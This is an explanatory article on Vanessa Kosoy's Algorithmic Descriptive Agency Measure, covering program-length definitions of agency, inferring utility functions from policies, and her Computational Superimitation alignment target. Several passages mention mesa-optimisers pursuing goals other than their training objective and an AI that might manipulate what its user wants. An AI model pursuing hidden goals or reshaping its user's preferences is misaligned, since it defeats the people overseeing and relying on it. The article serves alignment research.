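# Vanessa Kosoy's Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM)

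## The problem of recognising an agent from its behaviour

The Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM) is a formula for scoring how much a system behaves like an agent, meaning something that pursues a goal based on its beliefs about the world. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. ADAM is one of the tentative definitions in this programme, which aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy hopes researchers could use such a theory to prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least to reduce the question to a set of assumptions they can check.

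Suppose we know only how a system would act in every possible situation, and have neither its source code nor its maker's explanation of what it is for. Can we tell whether the system pursues a goal, and if so, which one?

Kosoy wants a way to recognise agents from their behaviour for two reasons. The first is to learn human values. If people are at least roughly agents, an AI could find out what they want by inferring their goals from their behaviour. The second is to find the goals of agents that nobody set out to build. Evolution has produced some, and training may produce others. Alignment researchers call the latter mesa-optimisers, which are learned models that themselves search for ways to reach an objective, possibly a different one from the training objective. Nobody has written down the goal of such a system, so a theory that takes the goal as an input cannot help to find it. Kosoy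 lists the question as the fifth of the agenda's five key problems, under the name "descriptive agent theory".

### Policies, goals and beliefs

A toy machine illustrates most of the vocabulary. It has two buttons, A and B, and a lamp that is on or off after each press. The presses are actions, the lamp's states are observations, and the running record of both is the history.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lets the rule give a probability for each action, while Kosoy's definition of ADAM uses policies that always give a single action. Two examples of policies are "always press A" and stay-or-switch, which is "press A first, then stay with a button while the lamp is on and change buttons when it is off".

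A policy contains much more information than a log of what a system did, because it also specifies actions for histories that never occur. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat rewired to control an air conditioner. The room gets colder, the thermostat calls for more heat, and the room gets colder still. A log of ordinary winter days would not show this behaviour, but the thermostat's policy does, because it includes the action for histories in which calling for heat has always made the room colder.

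A utility function U represents the goal by giving each infinite history a value between 0 and 1. For someone who wants the lamp on, preferably soon, U could add 1/2 if the lamp is on after the first press, 1/4 if it is on after the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. Kosoy requires U to be computable, meaning that a program can work out its value to any desired accuracy after reading finitely many steps of the history. In this example, the first ten presses determine the value to within 1/1024.

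A prior represents the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose there is a 3/4 chance that A turns the lamp on and B turns it off, and a 1/4 chance of the reverse. Expected utility is the average of U over what might happen, weighted by the prior. "Always press A" gets 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected utility is 3/4. Stay-or-switch also gets 1 in the first case, but in the second it loses only the utility from the first press and gets 1/2, so its expected utility is 7/8. No policy has a higher expected utility, so stay-or-switch is optimal for this utility function and prior.

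The usual justification for representing a goal as a utility function is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. As Levine states it, if someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), they rank the lotteries by the expected value of some function u, which is unique up to a change of scale and zero point. Kosoy counts such theorems as evidence for expected utility but gives more weight to the body of work built on it, such as game theory and control theory. The theorem helps little in recognising an agent from its behaviour, because it starts from a full list of preferences between lotteries whose odds are known. A policy contains no such list, and the odds the agent has in mind are part of what one is trying to discover.

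### Program length and the constant

The remaining terms concern simplicity. A universal Turing machine (UTM), written M, can run any program. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory and an interpreter for one programming language is an example. The choice of M determines the language in which we measure the length of programs.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Similarly, K(π) for a policy π is the length of the shortest program that takes in a history and returns the action π prescribes, and K(U)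 for a utility function U is the length of the shortest program that evaluates U.

These numbers depend on the machine, but only to a limited degree. Suppose the shortest program for some object on machine N is 40,000 bits long, and an interpreter for N's language takes 5,000 bits on machine M. Then M can run the interpreter followed by the program, so the object's complexity on M is at most 45,000 bits. The same interpreter works for every other object, and an interpreter for M's language on N bounds the difference in the other direction. Changing the machine therefore changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for all objects. Two quantities that differ by at most a fixed amount in this way are called "equal up to a constant", or equal up to O(1).

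All results in the theory of ADAM hold only up to a constant that depends on the choice of language. The difference between a policy that scores 12 bits and one that scores 15 is therefore meaningless, because a change of language could reverse their order. Only the behaviour of scores that grow very large is meaningful, since any constant is small compared with them.

The Solomonoff prior, written ζ_M, formalises Occam's razor by giving shorter programs more weight. It treats every program for M as a hypothesis about how the world produces observations, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The rule "A turns the lamp on and B turns it off" takes a short program, so it gets a comparatively large weight. Adding forty arbitrary exceptions to the rule takes a few hundred more bits, and each extra bit halves the weight.

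AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is the policy that maximises expected utility under a Solomonoff prior. At the lamp machine, AIXI would weigh all the programs that fit the presses so far and choose the button with the highest expected utility across them. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output.

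*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts with AIXI, for which one picks a machine and a utility function and derives the ideal policy. In the descriptive problem, the policy is known but may be far from ideal, and the machine and utility function are unknown. An Alignment Forum post, *normative vs descriptive models of agency*, divides the whole field in the same way, into the search for an ideal agent and the attempt to understand agents "in the wild".

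### Why optimality is an empty test

Every policy is optimal for some utility function and some prior, so testing for such optimality cannot distinguish an agent's policy from any other.

A policy that presses buttons according to a long table of random digits, ignoring the lamp, is still optimal for some utility function. One such function gives 1 to any history in which every press agrees with the table, and 1 − 2⁻ⁿ to a history that first departs from it at press n. The policy gets the full value of 1 whatever the lamp does, so it is optimal under every prior. A utility function is contrived if it rewards a policy simply for doing what it does, and one can build such a function for any computable policy.

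The choice of prior can also make the table-reader optimal, even when the goal is the sensible one of having the lamp on. Under one such prior, the lamp stays on as long as the presses follow the table and goes dark for ever at the first departure. Even a Solomonoff prior can have this problem, because one can design a machine M on which the shortest programs all describe worlds where departing from the table turns the lamp off for ever.

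An even easier way to describe anything as an agent is to give it a constant utility function, which assigns every outcome the same value. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that everything is then optimal, and so everything is an agent, but that such a description makes no predictions with any content, true or false. They define a non-trivial agent as one whose way of choosing differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. This excludes things that never respond to anything, but it doesn't limit how elaborate the goal may be, so one could still explain an erratic but responsive system by a goal tailored to its behaviour.

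Even when a policy clearly looks purposeful, the test cannot determine what its purpose is. "Always press A" suits someone who wants the lamp on and is sure that A turns it on, but also someone who wants the lamp off and is sure that B turns it on. Levine describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels the highway as the destination. An onlooker who sees only the flight could just as easily conclude that the drone's goal was to block the road. Levine writes that, without further assumptions, an agent's goal and world-model cannot be recovered together from its behaviour, even in principle, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Kosoy disputes the pessimistic conclusion that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drew from similar reasoning.

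### The price of an explanation

The contrived goals and paranoid priors above all contain something long and arbitrary, so Kosoy further assumes a preference for simple explanations. She requires the policy to be much more complex than the goal U and the prior that explain it. A fixed limit on the complexity of U and the prior would not work, because whether a goal takes fewer than 500 bits to describe depends on the programming language.

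The phrase "the optimal policy for U and this prior" is itself a description of the policy, and it is barely longer than the descriptions of U and the prior combined, so it is hard to see how a policy could be much more complex than its explanation. Kosoy at first concluded that program length was not enough and that the measure also had to account for time and memory. With those included, the comparison makes sense. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but perfect play would require either an enormous table or an enormous search.

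She later found that length alone can also work, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. "The optimal policy for U under the Solomonoff prior" specifies a definite policy but doesn't give a runnable program for choosing actions. K counts only runnable programs, so the shortest program for a policy that does well under such a prior can be far longer than the sentence that defines the goal, and a perfect policy may have no such program. Chess is no longer a good example for this version, since a short program can search the whole game if running time is ignored.

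Kosoy first set out these ideas in an informal note that preceded the 2023 agenda and called the quantity "goal-directed intelligence". A commenter on the note raised an objection that looks fatal. It relied on a construction that Leike and colleagues had used in their paper to show that if any aligned behaviour exists, some reward function has that behaviour as its optimum. Applied to an arbitrary policy, the construction gives a reward only as long as the agent has done exactly what the policy would do. In programming terms, this is a wrapper, a few lines of code that call the policy's program and check the agent's action against the result. Adding those few lines is therefore enough to represent any policy as maximising a reward. The commenter asked whether, if the theory penalises complexity, the penalty for those lines is supposed to separate agents from everything else.

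Kosoy replied that the wrapper contains the entire policy, so the reward function is about as complex as the policy it is meant to explain, even if the wrapper adds only a few lines. If the policy takes 10,000 bits and the wrapper 200, the explanation takes 10,200 bits, which is more than the policy alone. She considers an overhead of 200 bits very large, because an acceptable overhead has to be substantially negative.

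The commenter then argued that the policy can never be much more complex than the reward function, because any trick that shortens the reward function also shortens the policy, which can be recovered from it with another small wrapper. Kosoy agreed for that reward function, but replied that other reward functions may explain the same policy, and one of them could be far simpler than the policy. If such a function exists, the policy counts as goal-directed. If the contrived function is the best available, the policy scores about zero. This reply seems right, since every policy has a contrived explanation and the measure is meant to give no credit for it.

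Kosoy counts an explanation in terms of goal and belief only if it is much shorter than any program that achieves at least as much expected utility as the policy does. Comparing the explanation with the length of the policy itself would not work, because random presses could be added to stay-or-switch late in the game, where they barely reduce expected utility, and these would make the policy as complex as one liked without making it any more of an agent. Under Kosoy's comparison the added presses do not help, because plain stay-or-switch is a very short program that does at least as well. An explanation with a constant utility function also fails, because every program does equally well under it, including the shortest. Under the contrived utility function, the policy's own program achieves the required utility and is no longer than the explanation, up to a constant. A prior under which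 every deviation leads to disaster fails for the same reason, since it has to contain the policy to specify what counts as a deviation.

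## The definition and what it counts

Kosoy's formula turns this comparison into a number of bits. Write V(π) for the expected utility of a policy π under the prior ζ_M. The ADAM score of π is then

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ with V(π′) ≥ V(π).

A candidate explanation of π consists of a utility function U and a machine M whose Solomonoff prior ζ_M represents the agent's beliefs. V(π) measures how well π does according to that explanation. Among all policies π′ that do at least as well, the shortest program has length min K(π′), which is the number of bits it takes to pursue the goal as successfully as π does. The formula subtracts the explanation's complexity, K(U, M), which is the length of the shortest program that produces both U and M. The supremum is the smallest number that this difference does not exceed for any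 explanation, or infinity if there is no limit.

The definition also involves a second machine, M₀, which does not appear in the formula. M₀ sets the language in which K measures length, and it is chosen once for all explanations. M varies between explanations because it is part of the guess about what the agent believes.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which proposes a different measure, says g is roughly the complexity of the simplest utility function that describes π well. This is misleading because greater complexity in the utility function lowers the score.

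### A worked example

The program lengths in this example are invented. Suppose a policy reads its button presses from a random table of 10,000 bits. A utility function contrived to fit the policy takes about 10,000 bits to specify, and so does any policy that does equally well by that function, so this explanation gives the policy a score of about zero.

A simple goal doesn't raise the table's score either. Suppose that "keep the lamp on", together with a prior, takes 300 bits. A 50-bit program that always presses A does at least as well as random presses, so this explanation gives 50 − 300 = −250 bits. The overall score cannot fall much below zero, because a constant utility function can always be used instead and takes only a few bits.

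Suppose a chess program is 5,000 bits long and has a 300-bit explanation, which covers the goal of winning and a prior over opponents. If a 700-bit program, made up of those 300 bits and a 400-bit routine for exhaustive search, plays at least as well, then the explanation's score is at most 700 − 300 = 400 bits, rather than 5,000 − 300 = 4,700. The longer program may use its extra length for opening lines and shortcuts that save time, but saving time does not raise the score.

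The 400-bit search routine also works for other goals and for any computable prior. With such priors, no explanation could score much more than 400 bits, however good the policy, which is the early worry of Kosoy's described above. A Solomonoff prior removes this limit because, apart from special cases, programs can only approximate the optimal policy.

A commenter on the 2023 agenda suggested a way around this, at least for policies with a limited number of internal states. A short program could try all such policies up to a given size and imitate the best one. Kosoy replied that no program can determine which is best, because their expected utilities depend on the Solomonoff prior. She added that a program could approximate these utilities if it knew some bits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. The first n bits of this constant are enough to work out which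 programs of up to n bits halt. But these bits are incompressible, so a policy that uses 1,000 of them needs about 1,000 extra bits of program. Adding length can therefore keep improving performance without limit, which is why large scores are possible.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The Solomonoff prior causes a further difficulty, which concerns the meaning of V(π). Some programs predict the first few states of the lamp and then never output anything again. Since no algorithm can filter them out, the probabilities of "on" and "off" at the next step can add up to less than 1. Kosoy's utility functions only give values to infinite histories, so expected utility needs a convention for the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to general utility functions and discuss the options:

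- **Death.** The missing probability is the chance that the history really ends. The utility function must then give values to finite histories as well.
- **Renormalisation.** At each step, one ignores the hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1.
- **Ignorance.** One considers every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations. These distributions form what is known as a credal set. The Choquet integral, a generalisation of the ordinary expected value, gives the lowest expected utility in the set.

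The choice can change which policies do "at least as well" as π. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. If an ended history gives no further reward, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. With the Choquet integral, an ended history is instead valued as if the worst possible continuation followed, which here gives the lowest reward, 1, at every step. Always choosing action 2 then has value 4/3, making it better than always choosing action 1.

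The death convention and the Choquet integral give the same value if rewards are never negative and zero is a possible reward, as for someone who wants the lamp on and gets zero reward while it is off. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

They also show that the Choquet integral can be easier to approximate. If a program can approximate a non-negative utility function from below, then a program can also approximate its pessimistic expected utility from below. The death convention doesn't guarantee this when rewards can be negative. These estimates rise towards the true value, but the remaining error is unknown, so a program can't in general use them to decide which of two actions is better. The optimal policy can therefore remain uncomputable, as ADAM requires.

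### Four properties and three open questions

Kosoy lists four properties of g that are easy to check.

AIXI has an infinite score if no program computes an optimal policy for its utility function and machine. With these as the explanation, AIXI is optimal, so any policy that does at least as well must be optimal too. Since no program computes such a policy, the minimum in the formula is infinite. The condition fails for some utility functions and machines. With a constant utility function, or on a machine designed to make AIXI expect a bad outcome from every button except A, "always press A" is optimal and has a very short program. Kosoy had noted earlier that AIXI is computable on some machines.

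The score of a computable policy π is at most about K(π). Since π does as well as itself, it is always among the policies π′, so their minimum complexity can't exceed K(π). Subtracting the complexity of the explanation only lowers the result. Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in the description of π that contribute to its agency.

There are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores. To construct one, fix a short explanation, say of 300 bits, for which no computable policy is optimal. There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, so even the best of them falls short of the optimum by some margin. A computable policy can come closer than all of them by reading the optimal actions for the first million presses from a table and always pressing A afterwards. If a million presses are not enough, a longer table will be, because U is computable and late presses therefore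 barely affect its value.

Now let πₙ be the simplest policy that beats every policy of at most n bits. Its program is longer than n bits. Any policy that does at least as well as πₙ also beats all those short policies, so it can't be simpler than πₙ. The minimum is therefore K(πₙ), and the explanation gives K(πₙ) − 300 bits. As n grows, the 300 bits matter less, and almost the entire description of πₙ counts towards its agency. Kosoy slightly prefers this formula to two close variants because she could not establish the same property for them.

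Changing the reference machine M₀ shifts g by at most a constant, because it changes each program length by a bounded number of bits and doesn't affect which utility functions, machines M and policies π′ the formula ranges over.

Much else about g is unproved. Kosoy conjectures that if a program generates policies by flipping coins, their average score is at most about the length of that program. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* states as fact that random policies score near zero, but this would follow from her conjecture, for which she gives no proof. She also leaves open how large the gaps between possible scores can be. A policy with n internal states scores at most on the order of n log n, because that many bits are enough to write it down, but it is unknown whether such policies can keep reaching scores proportional to n as n grows.

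### Strong agents with short programs

Another commenter on the agenda argued that some very capable agents would get low scores, because explicit optimisation takes little code. AIXI has computable approximations, such as AIXI-tl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. If such an approximation consists of a general algorithm of c bits, a utility function Û and an accuracy parameter n, its length is about c + K(Û) + K(n).

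A huge n can have a short description. The Ackermann function A grows so fast that A(4,2) has 19,729 digits, yet specifying A(k,k) takes only about log k bits. With n = A(k,k), the policy approximates AIXI extremely closely by any practical standard, and its program is c + K(Û) + log k bits long.

To bound its score, the commenter fixed M = M₀ and considered the utility function Ū that gives the best explanation of the policy. There are two possibilities:

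- Ū is no more than c bits simpler than Û. The policy's own program is then short enough to limit the score. Subtracting K(Ū) from its length leaves at most 2c + log k.
- Ū is more than c bits simpler than Û. One can then run the same algorithm at the same accuracy with Ū as its goal. This program takes c + K(Ū) + log k bits, so if it does at least as well, the explanation earns at most c + log k.

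Either way, the score is at most about 2c + log k. If c is 400 bits and k is 1,000, this limit is about 810 bits.

The argument assumes that an algorithm aimed at Ū maximises Ū at least as well as the same algorithm aimed at something else. The commenter found this plausible but didn't claim to have proved it. The assumption could fail because the approximation would miss short programs that halt only after more than A(k,k) steps. The commenter thought it would be odd if ADAM worked only because of such programs.

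The objection seems strong, and a similar argument applies to people. Whatever goal and prior best explain a person's behaviour, a short search program with an astronomical time limit would presumably pursue that goal at least as well. If so, a person's score can't be much higher than the length of the search routine. The policies πₙ above get high scores only by beating every shorter program, including those with astronomical time limits. No physically possible agent is likely to do this, so the current formula is poor at detecting the agents Kosoy wants to find.

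Kosoy replied that she was well aware of the problem, which is why she expects the version with unlimited computation to be only a toy model. A more realistic one would replace K with a measure that includes the amount of computation required. Her example was the measure C from her earlier note on goal-directed intelligence. Eventually she would like to base the measure on a "frugal universal prior", a planned replacement for the Solomonoff prior that takes computational limits into account.

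### Charging for time and memory

C applies to policies that a machine with finitely many internal states can carry out. A circuit of logic gates computes each step of the policy, and a program constructs the circuit. C combines five costs:

- the length of the program;
- the time it takes to run the policy, measured by the size of the circuit;
- the memory it takes to run the policy, measured by the depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of states, whichever is larger;
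- the time the program takes to construct the circuit;
- the memory the program needs to construct the circuit.

Kosoy compares constructing the circuit to training a model, and running it to using the trained model. C is a weighted sum of the amounts of the five resources used, with the two times replaced by their logarithms. Program length has a weight of 1. Because of the logarithm, a brute-force search through all strings of n bits, which takes about 2ⁿ steps, adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program.

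This changes the result for the chess program. Suppose that exhaustive search takes 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps and that time also has a weight of 1. The search program's total is then at least 6,700 bits instead of 700, which is more than the chess program's 5,000 bits if the chess program runs quickly. The explanation can again score about 4,700 bits, unless some other program with a low total plays equally well. With a weight of 1/10, the search program's total would be only about 1,300 bits, so the score can depend heavily on the weights, which the definition doesn't fix.

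In the earlier note, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

As in ADAM, g is the complexity of the simplest equally good policy minus the complexity of the explanation. Apart from the use of C, the main difference is how the prior's complexity is measured. It is now D, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in bits how far ζ departs from a default prior, ζ₀. This default gives each environment a weight proportional to 2 to the power −C, so it favours environments that take little computation to simulate and are short to describe. If ζ₀ made it equally likely that A or B turns the lamp on, a prior that gave these possibilities probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 would add about 0.2 bits, whereas one that ruled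 out either of them would add infinitely many. Kosoy saw this as an advantage, because it excludes dogmatic priors.

However, the KL divergence penalises a prior's certainty, not the length of its description. If a prior gives half its weight to ζ₀ and half to some arbitrary world, the penalty is at most one bit, even if describing that world takes a table of 10,000 random bits. The 2023 formula instead penalises the description length of M, and a machine that gives so much weight to such a world has to contain the table. The 2023 formula is therefore a better safeguard against priors that encode the policy.

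Kosoy then gave a version of the earlier definition without resource limits, with K in place of C and the Solomonoff prior as the default. She believes that increasing the penalty on time or memory can lower a policy's score by at most a constant but can raise it a great deal, as it does for the chess program. If so, a policy with an infinite score under no penalty would also have one under any penalty. Other policies might reach an infinite score only once the penalty is large enough, and Kosoy suggests using the smallest such penalty as another measure of intelligence.

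## Inferring a utility function and defining an alignment target

To compute g, one has to search for the goal and prior that best explain a policy, so the search also produces a guess about what the policy is for. To study this guess in a simpler setting, Kosoy fixes the prior ζ in advance and searches only over utility functions. This gives the semidescriptive measure

g0(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ],

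where the minimum again runs over all policies π′ with at least as much expected utility as π. Any utility function that attains the supremum, or comes close to it, is a candidate for the goal of π.

Suppose that, for some policy, "keep the lamp on" scores 3,000 bits, while the contrived utility function and a constant one both score about zero. Measuring program length in another language might shift each score by 200 bits, which would still leave "keep the lamp on" far ahead. A rock's best explanations all score within a few bits of zero, so a change of language can put them in any order. Kosoy therefore expects a stable answer only when g0 is high. She also has to hold the prior fixed while the language changes, because a different prior means different beliefs and can change g0 greatly.

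Even for the high-scoring policy, other utility functions score almost as well as "keep the lamp on". A version with an exception for the millionth press might take 20 more bits to describe and score 2,980, and a gap of 20 bits is too small to rule it out. The method therefore yields a family of utility functions, which is useful only if they agree on everything important.

An unknown prior adds a further ambiguity. Expected utility multiplies each history's utility by its weight in the prior, so doubling the weight of some histories and halving their utility leaves expected utility unchanged. Kosoy suggests trying to recover only the product of weight and utility.

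### The argument that simplicity is not enough

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy π. Even then, any reward function is possible, because the planner could ignore it and produce π regardless. They argue in two steps that the obvious remedy, preferring simple pairs, fails.

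They begin by showing that some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

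Applying the planner p to the reward function R produces the policy π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. Each of these three pairs adds only a few lines to the program for π, so each is close to the minimum. If we take a sensible pair, reverse its reward function and make its planner pursue the reverse of whatever it receives, the policy stays the same and the description grows by a few bits. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether people love or hate the things they pursue.

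The other step is to argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a conjecture and support it with qualitative evidence. A sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Some participants in a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, changed their view of the rational answer after hearing an argument.

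A critic objected that this shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. The shortest program for a person's policy might derive it from the person's real goals and biases. A coauthor of the paper replied that the sensible pair also determines how far each decision falls short of the person's goals, and that nobody has found a simple way to compute this from the policy alone. The conjecture seems plausible but is unproved.

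Kosoy disagrees with the first step. She accepts that the contrived utility function is about as simple as the policy, but rejects the rule that the simplest explanation is best. Under ADAM, an explanation scores well if it is much shorter than any program that does equally well, and all three absurd pairs fail this test. Zero reward for everything is a constant utility function, and rewarding agreement with π is the contrived one, so neither scores anything. Penalising agreement with π makes π the worst policy, so even the shortest program does at least as well.

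With the prior fixed, ADAM also distinguishes a goal from its opposite. If π scores highly for "keep the lamp on", every short program is worse than π at keeping the lamp on, and therefore better at keeping it off. Even the shortest program then does at least as well as π at "keep the lamp off", so π gets no credit for that goal.

This answers the first step without refuting the theorem behind it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which concern the planner or the reward and can't be derived from observation. ADAM's normative assumption is that agents pursue their goals more effectively than any much shorter program would.

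The assumption helps less with biases. A utility function that treats the social security effect as a genuine preference takes extra bits to describe, but a rival program may need about as many extra bits to perform well according to that function. The explanations with and without the bias could then score about the same, and ADAM would give no reason to call the effect a mistake.

### The uniqueness conjecture

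To find out how far the candidates can disagree, Kosoy turned to the most favourable case, in which g0 is infinite and π is the AIXI policy for some computable utility function. Some freedom remains even here. Changing the scale or zero point of a utility function never affects choices, and small changes to a limited number of rewards may not affect the optimal policy either. She therefore conjectured only that two utility functions with the same AIXI policy are locally equivalent. This means that for every infinite history x there are constants α > 0 and β such that

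U₁(y) = αU₂(y) + β

for all histories y that agree with x for long enough. The constants can differ from one x to another.

A commenter asked whether the definition should also allow transformations such as squaring, which keep outcomes in the same order. Kosoy said no, because these change expected utilities. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 1, which has an expected utility of 0.5. Squaring reduces the 0.6 to 0.36 but leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so the gamble becomes the better option.

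The same commenter asked about changing the utility function on histories far from any that the optimal policy produces, and Kosoy conceded that such changes make the conjecture false. Suppose the AIXI policy for U₁ never starts by pressing B. Let U₂ be the same as U₁, except that it gives 0 to every history that starts with B. The policy is still optimal because the change only makes the alternatives worse. But after an initial B, U₂ is constant while U₁ still depends on the lamp, so the two are not locally equivalent.

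Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations, and not on actions.
- Use "instrumental" reward functions, which roughly speaking reward the state of the environment and not the agent's own behaviour.
- Compare the utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce. Kosoy warned that this might not be enough for superimitation, which means pursuing the same goals as an observed agent but more effectively. A more effective policy may take actions that the original never takes.
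- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would not have taken. It is unclear how to extend this to policies with finite scores.

Another commenter then found a counterexample in which utility depends only on observations. Let k be the number of times the lamp is on before it first goes off. Let U₁ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and U₂ = 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, with both equal to 1 if the lamp never goes off. Suppose that, for every n, always pressing A maximizes the probability that k is at least n. Both functions increase with k, so "always press A" is optimal for both.

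One can design a machine for which this policy is optimal. Its Solomonoff prior assigns probability 3/4 to the rule "A turns the lamp on and B turns it off" and divides the rest among other programs. After three presses of A, with the lamp lit each time, pressing A again gives an expected U₁ of at least 3/4 × 15/16 + 1/4 × 7/8, or about 0.92. Pressing B gives at most 3/4 × 7/8 + 1/4 × 1, or about 0.91. By the same calculation, A is the better choice after any number of such presses, and also for U₂.

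Now consider the history in which the lamp is always on. Both functions equal 1 there, so local equivalence requires α + β = 1. It also requires

1 − 2⁻ⁿ = α(1 − 3⁻ⁿ) + β

for every large n, because histories with n lit lamps followed by a dark one come arbitrarily close to the history that is always lit. Together these give α = (3/2)ⁿ, which is about 58 for n = 10 and about 3,325 for n = 20. No constant α can satisfy this, so the two functions are not locally equivalent.

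The difference would matter to an AI with more options than the agent it observed. Suppose the AI can either light the lamp exactly once or take a gamble with a 60% chance of keeping it on forever and a 40% chance of never lighting it. Lighting it once is worth 1/2 under U₁ and 2/3 under U₂, while the gamble is worth 0.6 under both. The AI should gamble under U₁ but not under U₂, and it could never learn which utility function is right by watching someone always press A.

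However, "always press A" has a very short program, so its g0 is a small constant. The counterexample therefore doesn't settle whether the conjecture holds when g0 is infinite, the case Kosoy set out to study. The commenter suspected that the conjecture fails there too, but found it hard to construct an example with an uncomputable policy.

Superimitation might not need a unique utility function. Kosoy conjectured in her earlier note that if two explanations both give a policy a high enough score, a policy optimal under one is nearly optimal under the other. An AI could then use either. She later came to think her formal statement of this conjecture was false as well, though another version might work.

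### From a utility function to an aligned AI

Kosoy uses inferred utility functions mainly to define what an AI should do. Under her Criterion A, an AI is aligned if it optimises the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs. A user who wants an AI with more accurate beliefs than their own can still have one, because the AI can start from the user's beliefs and learn from more evidence. An AI that starts from very different beliefs might accept a hypothesis that the user would reject, such as that it lives in a simulation whose operators reward it for serving them.

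Kosoy's informal proposal for meeting this criterion is Computational Superimitation (COSI), which she earlier called PreDCA and then Physicalist Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI works out which computations are running, which of those are agents, which agent is the user and what the user's utility function is. It discards hypotheses with no user or with several. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function inferred for the user in each. This specifies what the AI should optimise, but Kosoy does not yet have a feasible algorithm for optimising it.

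The account of which computations are running comes from Formal Computational Realism (FCR), formerly called infra-Bayesian physicalism. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes FCR as a formal version of the view that to exist is to be a computation running somewhere in the universe. The idea is easier to see with a collection of answer sheets that each answer every computation, most of them with mistakes. A physical history is consistent with some sheets and rules out others. The paper counts 7 × 9 as running if every remaining sheet gives the same answer to it. If some remaining sheets give 16 and others 42, nothing in that history can depend on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

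Finding the program that amounts to the user gives the user's whole policy, whereas observing the user with a camera gives only a log of behaviour. It also avoids having to decide whether a person's actions are muscle movements or signals leaving the brain, and whether an inner monologue counts as an action.

ADAM is used to decide which of the running programs are agents, which requires a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the user doesn't count as an agent and the AI discards the true hypothesis. If it is too low, an insect in the room might count. Kosoy warns of an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist shares a teleporter with a fly and is merged with it. She gives no value for the threshold. Because of the short-program objection, people may not score much higher than insects under the current formula, so it is doubtful that any value would work.

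Kosoy uses cause and effect to identify the user among the agents. Suppose the AI starts up in a room with one person, who reads everything it writes on a screen while it watches them through a camera. Each quickly affects the other, and no other agent is in such a tight feedback loop with the AI. FCR's notion of causality should also make it possible to tell when the AI begins to influence the user. The AI infers the user's goals only from the time before that, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

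### Applying the plan to people

Kosoy expects the inference to be exact only as the score g tends to infinity, but an agent with an infinite score is already optimal, so an AI can't improve on it. For an agent with a finite score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out any gain from pursuing it better. Kosoy proposes to solve this by giving the AI some advantage over the original agent.

The AI could be given extra actions and observations, but she finds this disappointing because she wants it to be better at thinking, not just better connected to the world. She prefers to give it faster hardware, or the ability to run computations that the original can't. The mathematics would then compare two agents that both approach optimal behaviour, with the AI approaching it faster. No theorem yet shows that the gain would outweigh the errors, and the gamble with the lamp shows how a small ambiguity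 can become important once new options appear.

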